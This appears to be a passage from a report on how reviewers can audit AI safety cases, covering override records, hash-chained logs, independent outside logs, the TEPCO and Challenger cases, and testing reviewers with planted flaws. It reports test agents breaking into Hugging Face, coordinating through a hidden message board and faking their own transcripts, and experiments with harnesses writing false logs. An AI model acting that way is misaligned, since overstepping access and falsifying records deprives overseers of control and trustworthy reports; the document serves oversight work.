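Suppose Model M's developer tests the filter that will ship, and the filter fails. The head of product decides to release the model anyway. A full entry for this override would have nine fields.

| Field | Entry for Model M | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test or objection | 6 of 40 attacks split into innocent-looking requests got past the filter on 2 March | Does the safety case report this test? |
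| Rule set aside | No more than 1 attack in 40 may get through | Was this the limit before the test? |
| Who objected | The engineer who ran the test, in her own words | Does she think the entry is fair and complete? |
| Who decided | The head of product, by name | Did this person have the authority, and what did they gain from the release? |
| Time | Objection 3 March, decision 4 March, release 6 March | Do emails and system logs agree? |
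| Reason | Monitoring staff will catch split attacks until the team fixes the filter | How many have they caught in tests? |
| Compensating measures | Only 20 vetted customers get the version that can run commands | Was this limit in force on 6 March? |
| Expiry date | 20 March | What happens if the filter still fails then? |
| Later outcome | Team fixed the filter on 29 March; staff had found two split attacks | Who approved the nine days after expiry? |

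The entry changes how a reviewer should read the safety case, which treats the filter and the monitoring staff as separate protections, each with its own claim. The head of product used the staff to excuse a failure of the filter. For about three weeks, stopping the split attacks that got past the filter therefore depended on the staff, and the entry does not include their success rate.

The expiry date is meant to prevent what happened with the launch constraint. Mulloy could waive it flight after flight partly because no waiver made the next one harder to get. If each waiver lapses, someone has to write a new reason for each renewal, and a reviewer can compare the sixth reason with the first. A different person should approve each renewal, preferably one who is not responsible for the schedule.

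An override can be the right decision, because the rule may be badly written or the objector may be wrong. A company that never overrode anything would sometimes delay useful products for no good reason. The reviewer's job is to check whether the decision-maker answered the objection the engineer actually made.

### A named person on every decision

A missing override entry could mean that nobody objected or that nobody wrote the objection down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a record for every consequential decision, with a named person who owns it. Before acting on a decision, staff would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Afterwards, they would add what happened. If nobody challenged the decision, someone would have to say so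 in writing.

The proposal also covers decisions made long before a release, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. These early decisions can matter a lot. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month the agents broke into Hugging Face.

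Under the proposal, the supervisor who reads the full record would be an independent team inside the company with an employee's access, outside funding and the power to halt certain actions. The public would get a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for withholding anything else. For Model M, the public would learn that the head of product, identified by name, overrode a warning. Only the supervisor would see the method of attack and the engineer's name.

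Keeping objectors' names from the public is meant to let junior staff object without being punished. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. They compare the protection they want for challengers to that in Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. But withholding names from the public does little against a vindictive manager. The head of product knows who tested the filter, so the engineer's safety would depend on the supervisor and on whatever legal protection she has.

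Nobody has tested the proposal, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions. The first step is only for companies to publish a summary, since one company can do that alone. But until a supervisor exists, no outsider could compare the summary with the full record, so a developer could write a flattering one with little risk of being caught.

They also concede that people who face too much personal risk will choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. They would therefore judge how someone decided rather than how things turned out. The test is whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. This is the right standard, though reviewers would find it hard to keep to after a disaster. The Challenger decision fails it even without hindsight, because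 the officials responsible for the launch never received the warning.

### The override field in the Decision Trace Schema

Software can force people to fill in some of these fields. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) specifies a format for logging the decisions of automated systems, such as fraud detectors. Every entry must state whether a person overrode the system. If someone did, the entry is valid only if it also gives the system's original output, the output that replaced it, the time, the reason and a coded identity for that person.

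Each entry also contains a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and the hash of the entry before it. Editing an existing entry breaks this chain, so staff record later outcomes in new, linked entries and leave the original unchanged. This practice would suit the last row of the Model M table.

The format has no field for an objector, compensating measures or an expiry date. These omissions are understandable, since Solozobov designed it mainly to record a person correcting a machine, whereas Model M's head of product overrode a colleague. The format can record one person overruling another as two linked entries, but only if the first person made a decision. It has no obvious place for an engineer who merely advised against release.

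Solozobov also warns of "override accumulation", in which overrides become so normal that reviewers stop noticing them, much as happened with NASA's waivers. A mandatory field makes overrides easier to count, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons are good, since the software would accept "business need". The chain of hashes can reveal that an entry was changed, but not that one was never made, so reviewers need separate proof that the record is complete.

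### How staff respond to record-keeping

For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and invited those who reported relevant experience until 100 had responded. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less. The questions were about record-keeping in general rather than overrides.

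Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behaviour, often by documenting their work more carefully. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and 16 said that their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details.

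One respondent to a survey by Chappidi and colleagues described people making mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. This is the only specific account of altered records that they quote. They also list tactics such as adjusting the timing of entries or describing events sympathetically, but their survey can't show how common any of these practices are. An auditor who looked only at the current version of the altered records would not have noticed the changes, so a reviewer should ask for the full edit history or take copies on dates that the developer doesn't know in advance.

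People may also keep things out of a record because they expect it to count against them. Forty-seven of the survey's respondents said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If Model M's developer ranked its teams by their number of overrides, the teams would probably record fewer, whether or not they made fewer. This complicates the proposal in *Who Can Say No?*, which depends on consequences for named people, and is a good reason to attach those consequences to hiding or ignoring a warning rather than to the override itself.

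### Signs of a gamed record

Entries written after the event are the easiest sign to check. The innocent explanation is urgency, as when somebody decides at midnight and writes it up the next morning. An honest late entry normally gives both times, which a reviewer can compare with the time the software saved the entry. The reviewer can also ask for the message in which the objection first appeared. An entry dated 4 March that relies on a test from 10 March cannot have been written in full on that date. If staff log routine decisions the same day but take weeks to log the ones that went badly, urgency doesn't explain the pattern. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, dissent logged afterwards shows that someone heard the objection, not that it could have changed anything.

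A long period without overrides can be a good or bad sign, and how strong the evidence is depends on how many decisions the company made. Suppose that in an ordinary company, one decision in ten goes ahead despite a failed test or an objection. The chance of seeing no overrides in 10 decisions is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an empty record is weak evidence. Over 50 decisions, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but a reviewer can estimate a real one from the developer's earlier years or from similar companies.

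If the record shows no overrides, the developer may have stopped and fixed the problem every time a test failed. In that case there will be delayed releases, repeated tests and plans that changed after someone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. If a company has no overrides and a dozen changed decisions, its process is probably working. If it has neither, the reviewer should find out whether its tests are too easy and whether its staff have given up objecting. Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite a rule in the Talmud that the accused went free if every judge voted to convict, on the reasoning that judges who found nothing to say in his defence had stopped looking.

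A developer can also avoid an override by loosening the limit. When NASA's engineers designed the booster joint, they expected no erosion of the O-rings. After erosion appeared, managers accepted a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches because a seal with 0.095 inches missing had held in the laboratory, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable figure to 0.125 inches. A member of the Rogers Commission suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased, and he agreed.

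Limits can move for good reasons, and those later tests were real. To judge whether a change was justified, a reviewer can check whether the evidence for the new limit existed before a result broke the old one, and whether the developer has ever tightened a limit after bad news. NASA had reason to tighten a limit in 1985, when a seal in a different joint of the booster lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the predicted maximum. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too. The simplest precaution is to treat any limit relaxed after a failed test as an override and require a full entry for it.

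The hardest sign to interpret is a decision that moves into an unrecorded conversation. People need to think aloud, and engineers will say less if they know every word is being written down. Thiokol's managers had a fair reason to mute the line, since NASA had just challenged their analysis and they wanted to discuss it. Even without a transcript, a reviewer can ask what the group's position was before and after the conversation, and what new information explains the change.

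Thiokol first refused to launch below 53°F, then recommended launching at about half that temperature. Mason testified that the important new point was a set of tests in which O-rings had still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. The tests were relevant to erosion, but they did not settle Boisjoly's main worry, that cold rubber would move into place too slowly. Neither he nor Thompson had changed his mind. When a private conversation turns a refusal into an approval, the people who objected should state in their own words whether anyone has answered their objections. NASA did not ask Boisjoly or Thompson for such a statement, and Mulloy testified that he did not know what anyone at Thiokol had said while the line was muted.

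## Checking the file against records the developer did not write

A reviewer who doubts one document in a file can compare it with the others, but this check is weaker if the developer wrote them all. Suppose Model M's test report, monitoring logs and override record all show that the filter works. If the developer falsified one of them, it could have edited the other two to match. Making several documents or records agree on a false account is called coordinated misrepresentation.

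Likelihood ratios show why agreement among a company's own documents is weak evidence for a claim. Suppose that when a claim is true, each further company document agrees with it 95% of the time, with clerical errors explaining the rest. When the claim is false and the company has tidied its files, each document agrees 99% of the time. Three matching documents then move a reviewer from 50% confidence in the claim to 47%. Now suppose a contractor's log would agree 95% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A matching log moves the reviewer from 50% to 95%. These figures are invented to illustrate a real difference between the two kinds of document.

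Comparing the developer's documents with each other still catches honest mistakes and careless lies. To catch a careful lie, the reviewer needs an independent record of the same events, written and kept by someone other than the developer.

### TEPCO's inspection reports

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest electric utility, spent years concealing cracks inside its nuclear reactors. The American company General Electric (GE) had carried out the inspections, according to Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*. In *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*, TEPCO reported its own findings on 29 suspect cases and accepted that it had acted improperly in 16 of them.

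In six of the 16 cases, the English version of an inspection report mentioned cracks and the Japanese version did not. Anyone who compared the two would have noticed. In 1998, after an anonymous tip, ministry inspectors visited one of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. To prepare for their check of the records, TEPCO asked for mentions of the cracks to be removed from the English report so that it would match the Japanese one.

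At another reactor, TEPCO asked the plant's manufacturer to revise its data to match what the ministry had been told, then made further changes to hide the revision. At a third, workers had done some repairs in 1993 and others in 1995, and TEPCO asked GE for data sheets that dated all the welding to 1995. TEPCO also painted repair clamps black so that nobody would spot them, and used a metal plate to hide cracks from inspectors.

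A contractor's report is an independent record only if the client cannot get it rewritten. TEPCO was the customer of GE and the manufacturer, so it could ask them to change their paperwork, even though that paperwork looked like outside confirmation because it came from separate companies.

A GE employee told the Japanese authorities about the irregularities in mid-2000, according to NS Energy. Modern Power Systems, citing unnamed sources, reports that the regulator could not confirm the allegations when it first followed up, because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment in question. The regulator stayed in touch with the informant. *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo, recounts that the regulator announced the falsification on 29 August 2002 and that TEPCO admitted it the same day.

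The regulator then said the plants were safe, based on a calculation by TEPCO, according to a copy of the newsletter held by the American campaign group NIRS. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reports that TEPCO later admitted falsifying technical data on nearly 200 occasions between 1977 and 2002, compared with the 16 cases on its first list.

### Fixing the claim before opening the records

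Outside records help only if the reviewer knows what they are supposed to settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out a method for claims about AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code. A claim is auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and which version of it
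- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The method borrows from the standards for assurance engagements, which require an accountant to confirm that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting the work. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this first check, before anyone opens a log.

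An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records prove that an action broke the policy. It is supported if the auditor has evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm uses an agent that summarises documents and emails them, and states that "a person approves every external email". To make this auditable, Zhao rewrites it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in employee must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends anything. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails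 without attachments and allows an employee to approve a batch at once.

Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes the first, a separate authorisation server records each approval in the second, and the mail gateway adds an entry to the third whenever an email leaves the firm.

| What the auditor has | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings do not record what the agent sent |
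| B. For one email, an approval at 10:02:11 and a delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment in all three logs | This email complied | Three separate writers agree, but every other March email still needs checking |
| C. A delivery and a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but no approval in the server's complete log | March claim contradicted | One proven exception is enough |
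| D. An email with no approval reference, sent in an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email | The approval may have been in the lost log |
| E. A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have sent it from the same account |

In case C, the policy required an approval on the server. An employee may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the agent's software wrote the only record of that click. Model M's developer could make the same mistake by offering a note in its own release software as proof that the safety team had approved the release.

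Case D would worry a reviewer of safety cases more than it worries an auditor. If the lost log would have proved a violation, losing it changed the verdict from "contradicted" to "undecidable". A developer could therefore benefit from losing logs, unless reviewers reject an undecidable claim just as they reject a claim whose required test is missing.

### What a hash chain leaves out

Developers often offer a hash chain, like the one in the Decision Trace Schema, as proof that a log is trustworthy. Each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, so altering an entry breaks the chain from that point on.

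Whoever controls the whole log could alter entry 12 and recalculate everything that follows. To prevent this, the developer can deposit the latest code with an outsider as a checkpoint. A digital signature adds proof of who issued the entries. Together these protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the checkpoint. Integrity is separate from completeness, which requires every event to have an entry.

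Zhao proves that integrity checks cannot establish that a log is complete. For example, an agent might send only emails a and b in March, both with approval, or it might also send email c without approval and leave it out of its log. The log contains a and b in both cases, so the hashes, the signature and the outsider's checkpoint are also identical.

An auditor who has only this material must reach the same verdict in both versions. Because "supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". The same argument applies to any log from which the agent could have omitted a violation, however strong the cryptography.

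The proof assumes that the company and its agent may omit actions but never invent them, and that outside writers accurately record what passes through their systems. TEPCO broke the first assumption when it asked for false welding dates. Dropping that assumption doesn't make the hash chain more reliable, because a company that can also invent entries has more ways to produce a clean log. The second assumption matters more in practice, because a gateway that the company's own staff can switch off offers much less assurance.

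Reviewers have an advantage here because one outside record can be enough to contradict a developer's claim, while supporting the claim takes outside records that would have revealed any violation. Zhao has not tested the method with real auditors, so nobody knows how often they would reach the right verdict.

### A second log outside the developer's software

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested hash chains and outside logs. They studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent by passing messages between the model and its tools. The harness also writes the log of the run. They found that none of sixteen widely available frameworks for running agents kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

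Researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check. A second log, kept by a separate program, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

The separate program monitors the two places a harness can't avoid. It records every message between the harness and the model, and every process that starts and every file that changes on the computer. Software then compares this log with the harness's own. An event missing from the harness's log may have been left out, and one that appears only in the harness's log may have been made up.

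In a harder test, Dai and colleagues altered 115 records that they had not used when writing the rules for the comparison. The comparison caught 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewritten passages and 38 of 43 fabrications. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because the final output of a run never goes back to the model, so the record of messages did not include it.

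The researchers then widened the list of harmless mismatches to ignore, which left only one false alarm. They had already read the records by then, so that figure is too optimistic. If 5% of logs were false, about 13% of flags would be correct at the original false-alarm rate and about 85% at the lower one.

A third test avoided this problem. The researchers fixed every rule before producing any of the records from 84 new runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them. SWE-agent, a popular harness, had been rejecting some of the model's replies and leaving both the replies and the rejections out of the log. A reader would have thought the log was complete.

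Careful reading was a poor substitute. One AI model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of clean records. Panels of three people detected 37% of the alterations. The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A reviewer who reads Model M's logs closely and finds nothing wrong therefore has only weak evidence that the logs are unaltered.

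An outside log can accurately record a false statement. In one experiment, a harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed, and the message log contained that false result. The process log contained the test's real result code, which showed that the report was false all 11 times.

These tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and the method assumes that whoever operates the outside log is honest. Dai and colleagues checked their own log against the copies that the model's provider had stored, and all 708 calls matched. That safeguard is weaker for a frontier developer, because the company that submits a safety case for Model M also hosts Model M. The provider's copy would come from the same company that wrote the rest of the file, so someone else would have to keep the second log.

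### The Hugging Face breach

Documents from a single company can also agree on something false when nobody is lying. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible.

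OpenAI did not at first know that it was responsible either. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity on its own network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI's agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, though Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the discovery of the credentials as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

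The two companies had, in effect, reconciled their records. The credentials, the name of an OpenAI server and an account that the agents had used for storage appeared in both investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day and wrote in that first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but connecting that activity with the breach required Hugging Face's records.

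Suppose OpenAI had submitted a safety case on 15 July claiming that its test agents had never broken into another company's systems. The staff who wrote it could have believed the claim, and the incident reports that managers had seen would have supported it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. For example, an alert on 27 June led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using shared software as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know the message board existed.

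The evidence points to a gap in what OpenAI recorded and understood rather than to deceit. Much of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but a company hiding its role would have had little reason to send Hugging Face the stolen credentials. TEPCO, by contrast, had known about its cracks for years and changed other people's records to match its own.

The agents also produced false records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, in which the agent had run a different command from the one shown. All the fakes METR saw were small. But a developer can submit such a transcript without knowing it is false, so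 a reviewer needs a record that neither the developer nor the agent can write to.

METR based its report on its interpretation of transcripts that OpenAI supplied, for dates that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could redact the result. The report therefore isn't an independent record in the sense used here. After METR complained that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing.

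The inside records did add evidence of the agents' motives that outsiders could not have seen. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face infers from some 17,600 actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Hugging Face's records were good evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of their motives.

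### Reconciling Model M's file

A reviewer of Model M can use all this to check whether the developer ran tests that it did not report. A register of tests helps only if the developer enters every test in it.

The reviewer first writes down the claim that the file reports every test of the shipping filter the developer ran between 1 February and 6 March. The reviewer's own policy requires the developer to report every such test, including abandoned ones. The reviewer then lists the outside records that should exist if the developer's account is true.

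| Outside record | Who writes it | What to compare it with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bills and job records | The cloud company | The register of tests | An unreported test, or a job with the wrong label |
| Drafts, final reports and invoices | Contractors who attacked the filter | The contractors' reports in the file | The developer dropped a finding or asked for a change |
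| Run logs | Outside evaluators | The scores in the file | The developer left out runs or changed the scoring |
| Incident reports | Customers, other companies and victims of misuse | The monitoring logs | Staff missed the misuse, or recorded it as something else |

The reviewer should get each record directly from whoever wrote it, because the developer could alter a copy before passing it on. TEPCO's case suggests that the reviewer should also ask contractors whether the developer requested any changes to their reports, and should collect records early, before anyone has a reason to destroy them. Developers can include permission for reviewers to do this in their contracts with suppliers.

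The auditor then compares the two sets of records in both directions. Suppose the cloud company's records contain 61 testing jobs in the period and the developer's register contains 52 tests, with 50 in common. Eleven jobs are missing from the register, and two tests in the register have no matching job. An auditor who only looked up the register's entries in the cloud company's records would find the two unmatched tests but miss the eleven jobs.

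Most mismatches will be innocent, as they were in *Hearsay*. Perhaps eight of the eleven jobs crashed in the first minute and one was a training job with the wrong label, which leaves two to explain. The two tests without a job may never have happened, or they may have run on a different account, in which case the reviewer needs that account's records too. The reviewer should decide what counts as a good explanation before hearing the developer's, for the same reason that Dai and colleagues fixed their rules before the third test.

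If an outside contractor's log shows that one of the two unexplained jobs was an attack on the shipping filter, the log contradicts the claim, and the reviewer can say so without knowing why the developer left the test out. Even if the developer explains both jobs, the claim still isn't supported, because the developer could have run tests on computers that the cloud company never sees. The reviewer can then offer a narrower claim, that the file reports every test run on the rented computers. The outside records can support this claim, and readers can see that it doesn't cover tests run elsewhere.

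### What outside records cannot reach

Compute bills can help reviewers find large experiments, but they are much less useful for finding small ones. Sending 40 attacks to a filter costs very little, and nobody would notice it in the bill for training a frontier model. A developer that owns its data centres may not have such a bill. Reviewers therefore usually cannot detect the private rehearsals that let a developer register only the tests it expects to pass, unless someone who took part reports them.

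Outside writers can also collude with the developer or be mistaken. GE suspended four employees during the TEPCO investigation, according to Modern Power Systems. A contractor that hopes for more work from Model M's developer has a reason to go along with it, so two records from writers who don't depend on the developer are better than five from its suppliers. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reports that the regulator found no problem with 14 of the suspect TEPCO reports and attributed those allegations to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and GE. A mismatch with an outside record is a reason to investigate, but sometimes the developer will be right.

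Some claims are about things that no log records. Zhao notes that even a perfect approval record cannot show what the approver understood, and that logs can't settle whether someone followed a rule that depends on meaning, such as a rule against disclosing identifying information. For Model M, outside records might prove that the head of product approved the release on 4 March with the failed test attached to the message, but not that the head of product read it.

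## Testing reviewers with deliberately flawed synthetic cases

A reviewer can follow every step described so far and still approve a misleading safety case, and usually nobody will find out. A regulator that has approved twenty cases without a disaster may have careful reviewers, honest applicants or good luck. One way to learn more is to give reviewers known-bad synthetic records, which are invented safety cases or decision records with planted flaws, and see whether they catch the flaws.

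### Planted faults in software, luggage and gun evidence

Programmers use this idea to check their own tests, a method called mutation testing. They copy a working program, make one small change that breaks it, such as swapping "greater than" for "less than", and run the tests on the broken copy. If the tests still pass, they are too weak to detect that kind of fault. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward for this method.

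Airports test people in a similar way. Real weapons are rare in luggage, and screeners are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's belongings and records whether the screener notices. At many airports, a screener who misses too many has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats. Earlier studies had reported rates of about 80% and 90%.

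Forensic examiners also take proficiency tests, but they usually know they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The Houston Forensic Science Center began hiding tests among its ordinary work in 2015 and extended them to six sections, from toxicology to digital evidence (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). For the firearms section, staff from a separate quality division fire the guns and package the bullets and cartridge cases the way the Houston police would. They mark many of the items with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners can't see, to track which gun fired each one.

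*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 hidden cases between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But examiners reported 225 (40%) of the 558 determinations for which the laboratory knew the right answer as inconclusive. The rate was 74% when the items came from different guns.

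The laboratory counted "inconclusive" as satisfactory. This was reasonable, since it had deliberately made some of the evidence hard to compare, but someone who heard only that the examiners made no errors would overestimate how often they reached a conclusion. Anyone testing safety-case reviewers needs to decide beforehand how to score "there is not enough evidence to tell". It makes sense to count it as a rejection, because the developer would not get approval.

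Scientific peer review is a closer comparison, because referees also read a written argument and decide whether the evidence supports it. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received papers with nine major errors planted in each. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the papers were real published trials with the authors' names removed. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of the three papers. The average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0.

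A referee who misses two-thirds of the errors in a paper but finds three major ones may well still reject it. A test should therefore record the number of flaws a reviewer finds and the decision they reach as separate results.

None of these studies tested people who review AI safety cases, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a trial that did. The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case found many problems, but nobody had planted any, so nobody can calculate what share of the problems the team missed. The closest experiments in AI mostly test software. For example, Dai and colleagues altered agents' logs to see whether comparing them with a second log would catch the changes.

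### 164 flawed decision records

Brandes planted flaws in decision records, which explain how somebody settled a question that had no obvious answer. Brandes considers a record good if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites understand the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes divides this standard into ten questions, including who decided, under which rule, what the decision does not establish, and where someone can challenge it.

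Brandes wrote three synthetic records. They concerned a disputed label in a dataset, an image for an advertising campaign, and a change to a clinical trial's entry in a public registry. Brandes then made 164 variants, each with a single flaw, and ran four automatic checks on every one:

- The schema check tests whether the record has the required sections, with the right types of entry in them.
- The profile check looks for extra fields that a particular kind of decision needs.
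- The content check looks for blank answers.
- The coherence check looks for parts that disagree, such as a rule that relies on evidence the record doesn't list.

This is how many variants each check rejected.

| Planted flaw | Variants | Schema | Profile | Content | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A required section deleted | 51 | 51 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| An answer left blank | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
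| A field needed for that kind of decision deleted | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts of the record made to disagree | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The schema check caught every missing section but no other flaws, so it missed 113 of the 164 variants. The other three checks each caught every flaw of the kind they were meant to catch, which is expected because Brandes designed both the checks and the flaws.

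Overall, the schema check detected 51 of 164 variants, or 31%. Brandes warns that this figure reflects only the mix of flaws in the experiment. With ten times as many variants missing a section, the same check would have scored 82%, even though its detection rate for each class of flaw would not have changed.

Brandes also emptied each record as far as the format allowed, to see how little it could contain and still pass the schema check. The schema check accepted the records even though all 19 of the fields that answer the ten questions were blank. The records named no claim, rule, reason or way to challenge the decision. The profile and content checks both rejected them.

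Two further records passed all four checks. One gave a false account of the labelling decision. In the true version, three people voted two to one, and a model's suggested label agreed with the minority. The false version reported that everyone had agreed. A reader could have discovered the falsehood only by checking something outside the record, such as the labelling platform's own log.

The other was an accurate record of a wrong decision. The system was supposed to flag a change to a trial's main outcome only if the researchers made it after they began enrolling patients. It flagged a change made before the start date listed in the record. None of the four checks could apply the rule, so they all missed the error. A person who compared the two dates would quickly find it, and the record also listed where to send an objection.

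Reviewers of Model M may need better access to outside records if they miss a false account that is consistent throughout, but they need to read more carefully if they fail to notice that the developer misapplied a rule to facts in the file.

#### Real statements of reasons

Invented records may be neater than real ones, so Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 online platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they restrict content, and these statements go into a public database with a field for why the content broke the rule. Brandes expected most platforms to use the field properly, but only 7 of the 25 statements gave a specific reason. Only one did under a stricter reading that required a factual finding about the item.

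One platform had filled a required field with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted copying a date from elsewhere on the form to get the upload through. The sample is small, 23 of the statements came from a single day, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes then checked. But the sample is useful for anyone inventing flawed records, because it suggests that a realistic bad record often has every field filled in.

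Brandes's experiment measured what software can detect. It did not test whether people make better use of a complete record than of an ordinary one, and a safety case needs a human reviewer for most of what software cannot detect.

### Building a test for safety-case reviewers

The test author first writes a sound safety case for an invented developer and model. Because the author makes up the facts, they know whether the model helps attackers, which nobody knows for certain about a real model. They write the whole file, including the test register, the logs and the records that outsiders would hold, and then make a copy with a flaw in it.

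It is usually best to plant only one flaw in each copy of a safety case. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a study in which researchers planted ten errors in each of five published papers. That suits teaching, because each paper gives a student plenty of practice. But if reviewers reject a safety case with ten flaws, the test author learns little about whether they would have noticed any one of those flaws in an otherwise good case.

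Here is one flaw of each class for Model M.

| Class | What the test author changes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Removes a trial in which moderately skilled attackers did much better with the model | The trial's entry in the test register |
| Weak evidence | Replaces a three-week trial with an afternoon one and keeps the conclusion | The description of the trial |
| Misleading argument | Tests only the chat service but makes a claim about every version | The price list, which includes a version that can run commands |
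| Coordinated falsehood | Makes the test report, monitoring log and override record agree that the filter passed | The log of the contractor who attacked the filter |

If the author deletes the trial from both the file and the register, even an excellent reviewer may have no way to find the omission.

Reviewers should have the same access in the test as they have at work. If they can normally question the developer, someone should play the developer and answer from prepared facts. They shouldn't get a contractor's log in the test if they can't normally get one. With only that access, they will probably miss most coordinated falsehoods, and the regulator will learn that its real reviews probably miss them too.

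The author also needs to mix in sound cases, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on flawed cases alone. The sound cases should resemble the flawed ones in length, style and subject, and no reviewer should see both the original and the altered copy. Reviewers should also give their reasons, because someone could correctly reject the file with the missing trial because they dislike its diagrams, without noticing that the trial is missing.

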